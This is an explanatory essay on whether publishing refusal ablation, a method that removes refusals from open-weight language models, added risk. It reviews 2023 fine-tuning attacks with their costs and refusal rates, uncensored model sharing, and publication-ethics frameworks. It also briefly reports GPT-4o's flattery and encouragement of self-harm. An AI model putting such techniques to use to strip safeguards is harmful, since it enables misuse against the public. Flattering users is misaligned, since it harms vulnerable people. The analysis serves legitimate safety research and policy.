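# Publishing a method that removes refusals from open AI models: the marginal-risk argument and its record since 2024

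## Open models, refusal training and marginal risk

Refusal ablation alters a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, so that it stops declining requests its developer trained it to decline. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues described it in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Two more researchers joined the original five for the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

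Arditi and colleagues worked in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and wanted to know how a chat model comes to refuse. Their answer also provided a cheap way to switch off refusal in models that anyone can download. The finding was dual-use, meaning that it helps both the people who protect a system and the people who attack it. They published it and claimed that doing so introduced no new risk, because fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples, could already undo refusals cheaply.

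### Weights, and who holds them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn a prompt into a reply. Training on many examples sets these numbers, and they determine how the model behaves, according to a July 2024 report by NTIA, the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications and information agency. The largest model in the refusal study had 72 billion parameters.

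An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who release weights keep back the training code and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The same report describes a scale of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose developers publish everything. The important difference here is between models that people use through an API and models that they can download.

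An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on computers the provider controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes the safeguards this allows in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The provider can watch for misuse, ban the customers responsible, run separate filters, strengthen its safeguards when someone finds a weakness in them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. A provider that publishes the model's weights permanently loses all of these options.

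OpenAI could withdraw an update to GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside evaluators found the April 2025 update to GPT-4o excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published on the day of release, notes that a determined attacker could train the refusals away, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

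Microsoft had run into the same problem in April 2024, less than two weeks before the refusal post. Its researchers released a model named WizardLM 2, and the company deleted it within hours. In a message that Android Authority reproduced, the team explained that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Several people had copies by the time the model was deleted, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that it was already all over the internet.

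Removing a model from a hosting site makes it harder for casual users to find, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. NTIA notes that people tend to run very large models in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown requests work. But neither obstacle stops someone who already has the file, and some developers do not use a central host. The French company Mistral, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

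A patch also fails, because users can keep running the old copy after the developer publishes a corrected version. Users who are concerned about the flaw will probably update, but those who want it will keep the copy they have.

People also get past the refusals of closed models, either with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or through the fine-tuning services that providers sell. This makes the distinction between open and closed models less sharp, although the provider of a closed model can at least respond.

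### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text and has little tendency to refuse requests. They then train it again to behave as an assistant. This second stage includes safety fine-tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so refusal is part of the model's learned behavior and doesn't depend on a separate component that checks requests.

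Behind an API that habit is one protection among several. In an open-weight release it carries far more of the load. A developer can package filters with the model, but, as Casper and colleagues observe, anyone who runs it can trivially disable them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go further. Writing for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, they treat safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. (They discuss separately the option of keeping hazardous material out of the training data, which limits what a model is able to do, whatever it agrees to do.)

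Refusal ablation acts on this remaining protection. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, which can be strongly present, weakly present or absent. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too. The models' other abilities changed very little.

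The strength of the "refusal direction" tracks whether the model will refuse, but the direction may represent something closer to "this is dangerous" than to refusal itself. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone who only wants to remove the refusals.

Descriptions of refusal ablation often call it training-free. Fine-tuning a model out of its refusals requires assembling examples of the desired behaviour and training the model further on them, whereas ablation is a one-off edit. Arditi and colleagues present it as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. A person still needs the model's weights, a machine able to run it and some technical competence. Because the method requires the weights, outsiders can apply it to open-weight models but not to a model behind an API.

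A stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed, by any method. Models stripped by refusal ablation are often labeled "abliterated".

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that something adds to what already exists, which is called the baseline. If four hardware shops in a town already sell bolt cutters, a fifth adds almost nothing to the risk of theft, even if theft with bolt cutters is a serious problem there, because anyone who wanted a pair could already buy one. The four older shops are the baseline. But if they keep their bolt cutters behind the counter and ask buyers for their names, while the new shop leaves a free pile by the door, the new shop's marginal risk is higher even though the tool is the same.

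Two months before the refusal post, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and set out a six-step framework for assessing it. They defined marginal risk as how much open models add to the risk of intentional misuse already posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. Under NTIA's similar definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it exceeds each of three baselines: the risk from comparable closed models, the risk from other technology and lesser AI models, and the risk from open weights already in circulation.

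When developers measure marginal risk against existing open models, the baseline changes with each release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, for example, OpenAI deliberately trained a version of it for dangerous biological work to see how far an attacker might get. On most of the tests, one or more existing open models came close to the same performance without such training, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The reasoning is sound as a comparison, but gpt-oss-120b then became part of the next developer's baseline.

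The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that successive model releases can substantially increase total risk even if the marginal risk of each seems acceptable. NTIA favours the marginal approach, but warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. It also notes that most research examines models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

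Marginal risk is still a useful concept. Without a baseline, a critic could blame a new model for everything a person might do with it, including things the same person could have done with a search engine. But the strength of a marginal-risk claim depends on its baseline, which whoever makes the claim usually chooses.

These definitions also concern the release of models, whereas Arditi and colleagues released a method. The natural baseline for a method is the other ways to get the same result and the models on which people can use them. In this case, the baseline was fine-tuning. Even if a new method makes no new result possible, it can add risk by letting more people achieve an existing one. So the comparison has to cover cost, skill and reliability as well as what is possible in principle.

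### Existence, numbers and harm

People arguing about models with their refusals removed tend to conflate whether such models exist, how many people make them, and how much harm their users can do.

It is easy to show that models with disabled safeguards exist, because one example is enough. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

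The number of people who remove safeguards from open models depends on cost, skill and motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users of these models have neither the ability nor any reason to do so. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might try into four tiers. The lowest tier is ordinary users, who don't modify the weights and rely on ready-made tools. Above them are skilled developers with a single machine, then professional engineering teams, and finally groups with resources on the scale of a model developer. A cheaper method lets people in lower tiers remove safeguards themselves.

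An easier method for removing refusals may increase the number of people who make modified models without a proportional increase in the number who use them. Tse and colleagues stress that one capable team can remove a model's refusals and release the result for ordinary users to download. If this already happens reliably for every important model, having more people able to do it may change little. But an easier method could matter a good deal if modified versions now arrive late or work poorly, because users would get better ones sooner.

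Harm depends mostly on what the model can do. Removing refusals adds no knowledge or skill, so a model that could not write working malicious software before still cannot. A million downloads of a weak model without refusals could therefore do less harm than a handful of downloads of a strong one. For this reason, Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison with the baseline on the day of release does not settle how much harm will follow. They cite DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a case where better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the safeguards fail.

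For the method to add risk, the refusals must also have been an obstacle. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks in 2026, safeguards hardly interfered. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Removing that model's refusals would have saved an attacker a little time on such tasks.

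## What fine-tuning had already shown by early 2024

For half a year before Arditi and colleagues posted their method, other researchers had been reporting that fine-tuning could remove a chat model's refusals at little cost. Arditi and colleagues cite three of these papers, from October and November 2023, as the existing techniques that their method simplifies. Three more papers, from October to December 2023, reported similar results. The marginal-risk claim depends on what these six papers showed and on how many people could do what they described.

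### Six papers from late 2023

In the widest test, *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations, including Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese models Baichuan 2 and InternLM. They used 100 examples, and the fine-tuning took about an hour on a GPU. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions on subjects that their examples had left out. The original models had answered between none and a quarter of these questions, and the altered ones answered at least 98%. The altered Llama 2 also answered more than nine in ten of the questions in Chinese and in French, although the 100 examples were all in English.

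Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning. Meta's version refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned version refused 5. Even without fine-tuning, a simple wording trick lowered the Llama 2 models' refusal rates to between 35% and 55% on another set of requests.

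*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, did the same to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and examined the quality of the answers more closely. Counting refusals can overstate how well the method works, because a model that never writes "I cannot" may still give useless replies. Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to judge whether each reply was a refusal, without telling them which model had written it. They also had one person rate how useful the replies were. The altered model averaged between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful".

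The other papers dealt wholly or partly with closed models. OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service. Customers uploaded examples, and OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on its own computers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used this service on GPT-3.5 Turbo and also altered the smallest Llama 2 model themselves. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, and Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, studied GPT-4, the strongest model at the time. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one of the methods developers use for safety fine-tuning.)

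| Study | Models | Examples and cost | Effect on refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight chat models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 examples, about one GPU-hour | Harmful answers up from 0–25.5% to 98–99.5% | Average scores within one point, except one model that gained 2.6 |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Llama 2, 7 billion | 10 examples; under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 | Harmful answers up from 1.8% to 88.8% (GPT-3.5) and from 0.3% to 50% (Llama 2) | Still sound on ordinary tasks |
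| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion; later also Mixtral | Under $200, one GPU | Refusals down from 95% to 0.6% (largest model) | Slightly higher on two tests (largest model) |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2, 13 billion | Under $200 | Refusals down from 99% to 2% | Slightly lower on most tests |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 examples, under $245 | Harmful answers up from 7% to 95% | Nearly unchanged |
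| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless examples | Harmful answers up from 0.8% to 71% | Less helpful in one version |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because each team chose its own questions and the methods of judging answers varied, from searching for stock refusal phrases to human review to grading by GPT-4 itself. Pelrine and colleagues also worded their test questions to coax an answer, although the original GPT-4 still refused nearly all of them. Their abstract mentions an even smaller number, 15 harmful examples, but that comes from an experiment in making GPT-4 spread falsehoods about one politician, which is a narrower result than a general loss of refusals.

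The GPT-4 results are the weaker evidence for a claim about open-weight models, because OpenAI could respond to them. Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to the company, which began to filter some harmful training material. Their examples still got through when they wrote their paper in November. By December, Pelrine and colleagues had found that the filter blocked Zhan's examples but missed most of their own attacks.

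### Harmless training data

A user could also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on popular general-purpose training sets, the kind a business might use to improve how a model follows instructions. The share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo fully carried out rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one of these sets and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama 2's share rose from near zero to between 12% and 19%. These increases were much smaller than those from deliberate attacks, and they varied with the training settings.

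Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something new, or the new training may push it towards helpfulness at the expense of caution. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helped, but did not fully restore GPT-3.5 Turbo's original safety.

The content of the harmless data matters a good deal. In the GPT-4 experiments, one set of 100 innocent examples removed most refusals, while a different set of 1,000 barely changed them. Providers could not catch such a set of 100 by filtering for harmful training material. Because harmless data could have this effect, someone might also have weakened an open-weight model by 2023 without intending to.

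### What fine-tuning asked of a user

Most of the money in the headline prices went on preparing training examples rather than on computing. Zhan and colleagues had to estimate the cost of training, at about $63, because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning publicly. Preparing their examples cost about $180, most of it for people to write requests that broke OpenAI's rules. Yang and colleagues generated their examples automatically but still checked all 100 by hand. Anyone starting from nothing had to be willing to assemble a set of harmful requests with matching harmful answers.

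Removing safety training took less hardware than it first appeared. Yang and colleagues used a machine with eight data-centre GPUs and left out the largest Llama 2 because they lacked the equipment for it. Later that month, Lermen and colleagues altered that model with a single GPU, which anyone could rent. Gade and colleagues estimate that the computing to create the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 cost about $553,000 and that undoing its safety training cost less than $200. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the computing time needed fell from tens of GPU-hours in 2023 to minutes by July 2024.

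The skill these attacks required is harder to measure than their cost. Qi and colleagues followed Meta's official instructions for fine-tuning Llama 2, and OpenAI's service gave them only one setting to adjust, so their attacks needed no special training technique. But the attackers in all six papers were researchers who knew how to set up a training run, notice when it had failed and test the result. The dollar figures don't include their time. Pelrine and colleagues mention that their attacks took substantial manual work on prompts.

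Refusal ablation did away with two of these requirements, since it needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

### What the researchers released and withheld

The six teams had similar findings but made quite different decisions about what to release. Lermen and colleagues kept the weights of their altered model private to keep others from misusing it directly, and withheld the training data and exact method to keep others from repeating the work and misusing the result. Gade and colleagues withheld the same three things because they were concerned that others could misuse the work.

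Yang and colleagues acknowledged a notable risk of misuse but described how they had built their data and trained the models. They argued that without openness, malicious people might exploit the weakness in secret while nobody worked on a defence. They also wanted developers to keep releasing open models. Pelrine and colleagues published the datasets from their GPT-4 experiments.

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before publication, withheld their most realistic harmful requests and the models' answers, and released their code but not all the data needed for the attack. To let others check the work, they added results on an older, public set of requests that they considered less practical for real misuse. They argued that releasing the code did not "significantly alter the accessibility of this attack", because ordinary fine-tuning could already damage a model's safety. This is a marginal-risk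 argument with ordinary fine-tuning as its baseline. Arditi and colleagues made the same kind of argument six months later.

Withholding methods and data probably achieved little in these cases. Lermen and colleagues kept their recipe private, but the title of their paper names the technique, and Yang and colleagues had already described a comparable process in detail. A copyist mainly lacked the data, which was the expensive part by the GPT-4 team's accounting. Withholding it could delay a determined group, but only by days or weeks at most. Telling the developer first made sense for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI could change its service, but with Llama 2 it could at best have influenced the next model.

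### Stripped models already in circulation

Many users did not need to fine-tune a model themselves, because other people had done it and shared the results. Gade and colleagues list versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon without guardrails, in several sizes, whose weights were already public. Zhan and colleagues used an uncensored version of the largest Llama 2 model as a tool in their experiment.

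The public versions were cruder than the researchers' own. Gade and colleagues compared their model with the top-ranked "uncensored" model derived from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The public model refused 13% of harmful requests on a standard test, while theirs refused 2%. When they allowed each model three attempts per request, the public model's refusal rate fell to about 2%. The gap was wider on their own, more varied test, where the public model followed between 60% and 80% of requests, depending on the subject, and theirs followed nearly all. A user willing to retry could get most of what they wanted from the public model, though its answers were less useful on average.

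Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched Hugging Face for what they call uncensored models and found 42 new ones in April 2023, a year before the refusal post. The monthly number rose from then on. They define an uncensored model as one that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content, so their count includes more than models whose refusals were removed. It includes some base models, which had no safety fine-tuning to remove. GPT-J, one of the earliest entries (March 2022), is a base model, as is the most downloaded model in the count, Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Lin and colleagues describe as having no moderation mechanisms. Other entries are models that developers trained to converse on examples with the refusals already taken out, so they never learned to refuse.

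Copies also inflate the total. Of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified by mid-2025, about three quarters are compressed versions of others, which need less memory and can run on cheaper machines. The researchers classified most models by inference, using their descriptions and the models and data they were derived from. A sample of 84 that they tested complied with 69% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. The April 2023 figure therefore shows that a community was already making and sharing models without refusals, but it should not be read as 42 separate cases of someone removing them. *BadLlama* lists models that confirm the practice had extended to the leading open-weight families by that autumn.

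### Public knowledge and practical ability

Anyone who followed AI safety research in early 2024 would have known that fine-tuning could remove refusals. In January, Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, also described the results on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in a brief for policymakers, warning that no countermeasure was yet guaranteed to work. The claim "already widely known" was true of what was possible and publicly documented.

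The 2023 papers give little indication of how many people could remove refusals by fine-tuning, because none of them measured how long a newcomer would take or how many would give up. The low prices suggest that money stopped almost nobody, but they don't show how many people had the data, the patience and enough experience with training to get a good result. The gap between the best public model and the researchers' own version suggests that doing it well still took some effort.

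People who only wanted answers that Llama 2 refused to give could already use shared versions with the refusals removed. An easier method could make the most difference to people who might remove refusals from the next model.

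## How researchers judged risky publications before April 2024

The teams behind the 2023 fine-tuning papers each decided what to release and what to withhold, but they could draw on earlier work. Two Oxford researchers had set out in 2020 when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and interpretability researchers had argued in 2023 about whether to publish their own work. By April 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had also recently proposed their framework for open models. Anyone deciding then whether to publish a way of removing refusals could have used all three, although none dealt with that kind of finding.

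### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse. A publication gives attackers little if they would have worked out the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another, or if they can't use it. Some attackers never read research or would not understand it, and some findings can't do damage without a lot of money and further know-how. Attackers can also exploit knowledge meant for defense. For example, the design of a system that detects machine-written text helps people produce text that evades it.

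The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it. Code matters more to people with less skill, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper, and trained weights matter to anyone who can't afford the training. Withholding code delays less skilled people, but a paper often prompts others to write the missing tools.

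Defenders, too, may already know what a paper reveals. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, who may well have found the insight on their own and would then learn little from its publication. Publication can also alert defenders to a danger, which is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse it. The benefit also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it spreads.

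Some weaknesses can be removed with a small change, while others may be part of how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence. One organisation can sometimes impose a solution on everyone, as when a company changes its website's code. Other solutions require many people to act, and they will be slower to do so if it costs them money or means changing their habits.

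Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret protects users less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door, and he showed how to derive it from an ordinary key. He said that no simple measure would fully solve the problem except giving up master keys. Owners all over the world would have had to replace their locks by hand.

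Researchers often defend a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers already revealed most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set both arguments aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team discounts its own contribution because of what other teams publish, no team has a reason to hold back, even when the field as a whole does harm.

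### The analogy with computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to an argument over GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

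OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, and published the code to help people prepare defences. They argued that malicious people could easily build their own version and that secrecy was a poor form of security. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 and released the result to show how easy it was. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the usual month or so before software flaws are disclosed.

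These arguments are sound when a fix is quick to write and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this was true of most AI misuse, because AI often imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would have to run it on everybody's calls and deal with the false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

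Their examples all involve AI used against people or institutions. A weakness inside a model is a technical flaw, like one in software, so the point about social habits does not apply to it. But whether a fix can spread depends on who holds the model, so an open-weight model that people have already downloaded has more in common with the locks than with software.

Shevlane and Dafoe also limited their analysis to security and deliberate misuse. They left out the wider benefits of open science, but accepted that these could justify publishing a finding that made misuse somewhat easier.

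### The 2023 debate among interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers worried instead that their work would speed up AI progress. This concern began with H3, a language model design described in a December 2022 paper. Most language models are transformers, which compare every part of a text with every other part, so the computing they need grows with the square of the text's length. The computing H3 needs grows only slightly faster than the length itself. Its designers credited work on "induction heads" at the AI company Anthropic. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the text and copy what followed it. A second design, Hyena, built on H3, and its designers also acknowledged interpretability research.

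Some AI safety researchers were alarmed that work meant to make AI safer had helped to make it more powerful. The discussion that followed led Hobbhahn and Chan to post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in April 2023. They asked whether findings from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, could advance AI capabilities faster than they advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

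Hobbhahn and Chan thought an interpretability finding could raise capabilities directly, inspire someone else's improvement, or supply tools that speed up ordinary development. They knew of very few such gains apart from the two designs. They found this only mildly reassuring, because they expected better interpretability to help safety and capabilities about equally. There might be so few gains only because the field was still too immature to help much with either.

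They proposed no general rule, but advised researchers to compare how much a project helps alignment with how much it could help capabilities, and to choose the audience accordingly. That audience could be a few trusted colleagues given a private document, readers of a specialist forum, or everyone who follows a major conference. They rated fundamental insights into how models work as the riskiest, methods of detecting what a model represents as less risky, and further evidence for a known result as very low-risk. They advised researchers who were in doubt to be cautious and consult someone more senior, because publication can't be undone. They also expected a few publications to account for most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers would be little evidence that a major one was safe.

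The replies ranged from favoring near-total openness to favoring a closed research community. Neel Nanda, who later co-authored the refusal study, opposed secrecy because the field was young, useful and needed people. He thought choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish, since research that would do direct harm once published was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper, later the lead author of the 2026 review of open-weight risks, made a similar point. He also questioned whether interpretability was the right category, because different kinds of it carry such different risks.

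Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large community that shared findings internally and kept them from everyone else. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he conceded that interpretability was probably not yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow its growth, but he expected the field to need secrecy before it achieved enough to matter.

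Much of the disagreement under the two posts was about how interpretability advances. One commenter argued that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that publishing clearly improved the balance between them. Another replied that the two could not be separated, because understanding a model well enough to align it would mean understanding it well enough to improve it. The commenter 1a3orn objected that the case for secrecy assumed one great insight that a small group could keep to itself, and that secrecy would do far more harm if interpretability instead advances through tools that thousands of people use and correct.

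The H3 case did little to settle whether interpretability research speeds up AI. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, posted in September 2023, described H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, but concluded that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. Mamba, a later design in the same line, then matched the best open transformers in training efficiency and was much more efficient at generating text. In March 2024 Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability speeds up AI. He admitted that his and Nanda's earlier view, that such designs were extremely unlikely to improve leading models, now looked substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, and being cited as an inspiration is weak evidence that the research was necessary.

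Participants in these discussions hardly mentioned attacks on models. None of the dangers that Hobbhahn and Chan listed involved someone breaking a model's safeguards. The closest danger on their list was that developers might train their models to pass published tests for deception without making them honest. Casper mentioned misuse once, in a general warning about hazardous research. When participants called research "dual-use", they meant that it helped both alignment and capabilities.

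In the comments on the H3 case study, one participant praised steering a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity as the only new alignment method to have come out of interpretability. Another replied that researchers routinely add or remove such patterns to check that a finding is real. Refusal ablation is a technique of this kind, but neither participant considered that someone might use one to undo a model's safety training.

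The omission makes sense given what these researchers feared. Many of them were thinking about future AI systems that nobody could control. That concern is a reason to withhold findings from other AI developers, whereas a flaw in a model's safeguards should be reported to its developers first. By the 2023 criteria, a method that removed refusals but left a model's abilities unchanged would also have counted as low-risk.

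### Six steps for assessing an open model

Kapoor and colleagues considered only misuse. They based their six steps for assessing marginal risk on threat modelling, the computer security practice of spelling out who might attack a system and how, and they tried the steps on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
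| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take images down, but the software is everywhere |
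| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | No known malicious use of open models | Tuned models depict specific people and need little skill; documented victims |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models, with better access to their own systems | Models run on laptops and phones; action against specialised models and distribution is feasible |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep their advantage in tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have |

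Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low in the first case and considerable in the second. The low rating applied to the open models of early 2024, and they expected that such assessments would need to be redone as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. All seven at least partly identified a threat, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and four did not set out their uncertainties and assumptions. A study of biological risk might show, for instance, that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without checking whether the same information can be found with a web search. Kapoor and colleagues added that these gaps did not make the studies wrong. The studies could not show, on their own, that open models had increased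 the risk, but the missing evidence does not show that the added risk is small either.

They acknowledged three limits to their steps. The steps do not compare the benefits of a release with its risks, or include what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, so they can't determine whether to release it. The steps cover only known kinds of misuse. They can also show that model developers and online platforms need to act together, but cannot make them do so.

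### Assessing a method instead of a model

Several steps of the assessment change when researchers release a method for altering models. The harm is one stage further away, because somebody has to alter a model before anybody can misuse it. The assessment has to consider both the people who alter models and the people who use the altered models, and it has to cover every kind of misuse that the model's refusals had hindered.

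In the second step, an assessor has to count fine-tuning and the stripped models already in circulation as existing risk. Refusals can hardly count as protection against a method that removes them, so the existing defences are those outside the model, such as spam filters, criminal law and the rules of hosting sites. Kapoor and colleagues had already discounted refusals in open models, noting that users could fine-tune them away. If an assessor accepts that position, a second way of removing refusals adds little risk.

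Evidence is harder to get for a method than for a model. Developers can test a model before they release it, but people will apply a method to models that do not exist yet, many of them more capable. This does not by itself increase the marginal risk, because people will be able to fine-tune those later models too. The risk grows if fine-tuning becomes harder or more expensive while the new method stays cheap, or if developers learn to block fine-tuning but not the new method. In early 2024 an assessor could only have stated an assumption about whether either would happen, as the sixth step requires.

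Unlike model weights, which are either available for download or not, a method can be released in parts. Researchers can publish an idea, a detailed description, working code or a finished tool, and each makes the method usable by different people. Publishing the idea may also alert developers to a weakness they could address in future models. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are more useful here than the six steps, which give little guidance on what defenders learn from a publication.

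The two frameworks conflict over how to treat earlier publications. Kapoor and colleagues use the existing situation as the baseline, which for a method includes everything other researchers have already published. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to the literature. The first approach better describes the consequences of a single decision, because nobody can withdraw the earlier papers, and ignoring them would mean blaming the new paper for harm they had already made possible. The second makes more sense as a policy for a whole field, where small additions can build up from paper to paper as they do from one model release to the next. A team that had found a cheaper way to do something already possible could therefore have justified publication under Kapoor and colleagues' framework, but would have had to drop its main argument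 under Shevlane and Dafoe's.

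## The authors' case for publishing, April to October 2024

Arditi and colleagues made their case for publishing refusal ablation in a few short paragraphs near the end of their April post. They asked whether it was "net good" to publish a new way of jailbreaking a model's weights, and concluded that doing so introduced no new risk. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project with Wes Gurnee, later wrote that the team had discussed the question somewhat at the time. By the final version of the paper, posted on 30 October 2024, they had dropped one of their premises and softened the conclusion.

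### The argument in the April post

Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. People already knew that open-weight chat models were vulnerable to jailbreaking.
2. Earlier studies had shown that fine-tuning on malicious examples could cheaply undo safety fine-tuning. Refusal ablation was simpler and cheaper still, but it was not the first way to jailbreak a model's weights.
3. The developers of every chat model in the study had also published the base model, the version from before safety training.
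4. Therefore, publishing the method introduced no new risk.

A one-sentence version at the top of the post relies on fine-tuning alone.

The general claim about vulnerability is true but adds little, because "jailbreaking" covers both clever prompts and changes to the weights, which are not equally useful to an attacker. On Llama 2 in 2023, a wording trick was far less effective than fine-tuning.

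The claim about fine-tuning carries most of the weight, and the 2023 studies gave good evidence for it.

The claim that nobody needs to remove refusals from a chat model if they can download a base model, which never learned to refuse, is weaker than it looks. A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions. Arditi and colleagues themselves note in an appendix to the paper that base models do not follow instructions by default. To get help from one, a user has to phrase each request as the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer, or else train the model to follow instructions. Training it requires the data and the training run that refusal ablation avoids.

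Skilled people could work from base models, and some had already used them to build chat models without refusals. The base models therefore show that determined experts had other options, but they are much weaker evidence about everyone else. The argument also depends on developers releasing their base models, and a developer could publish a chat model and keep its base model private.

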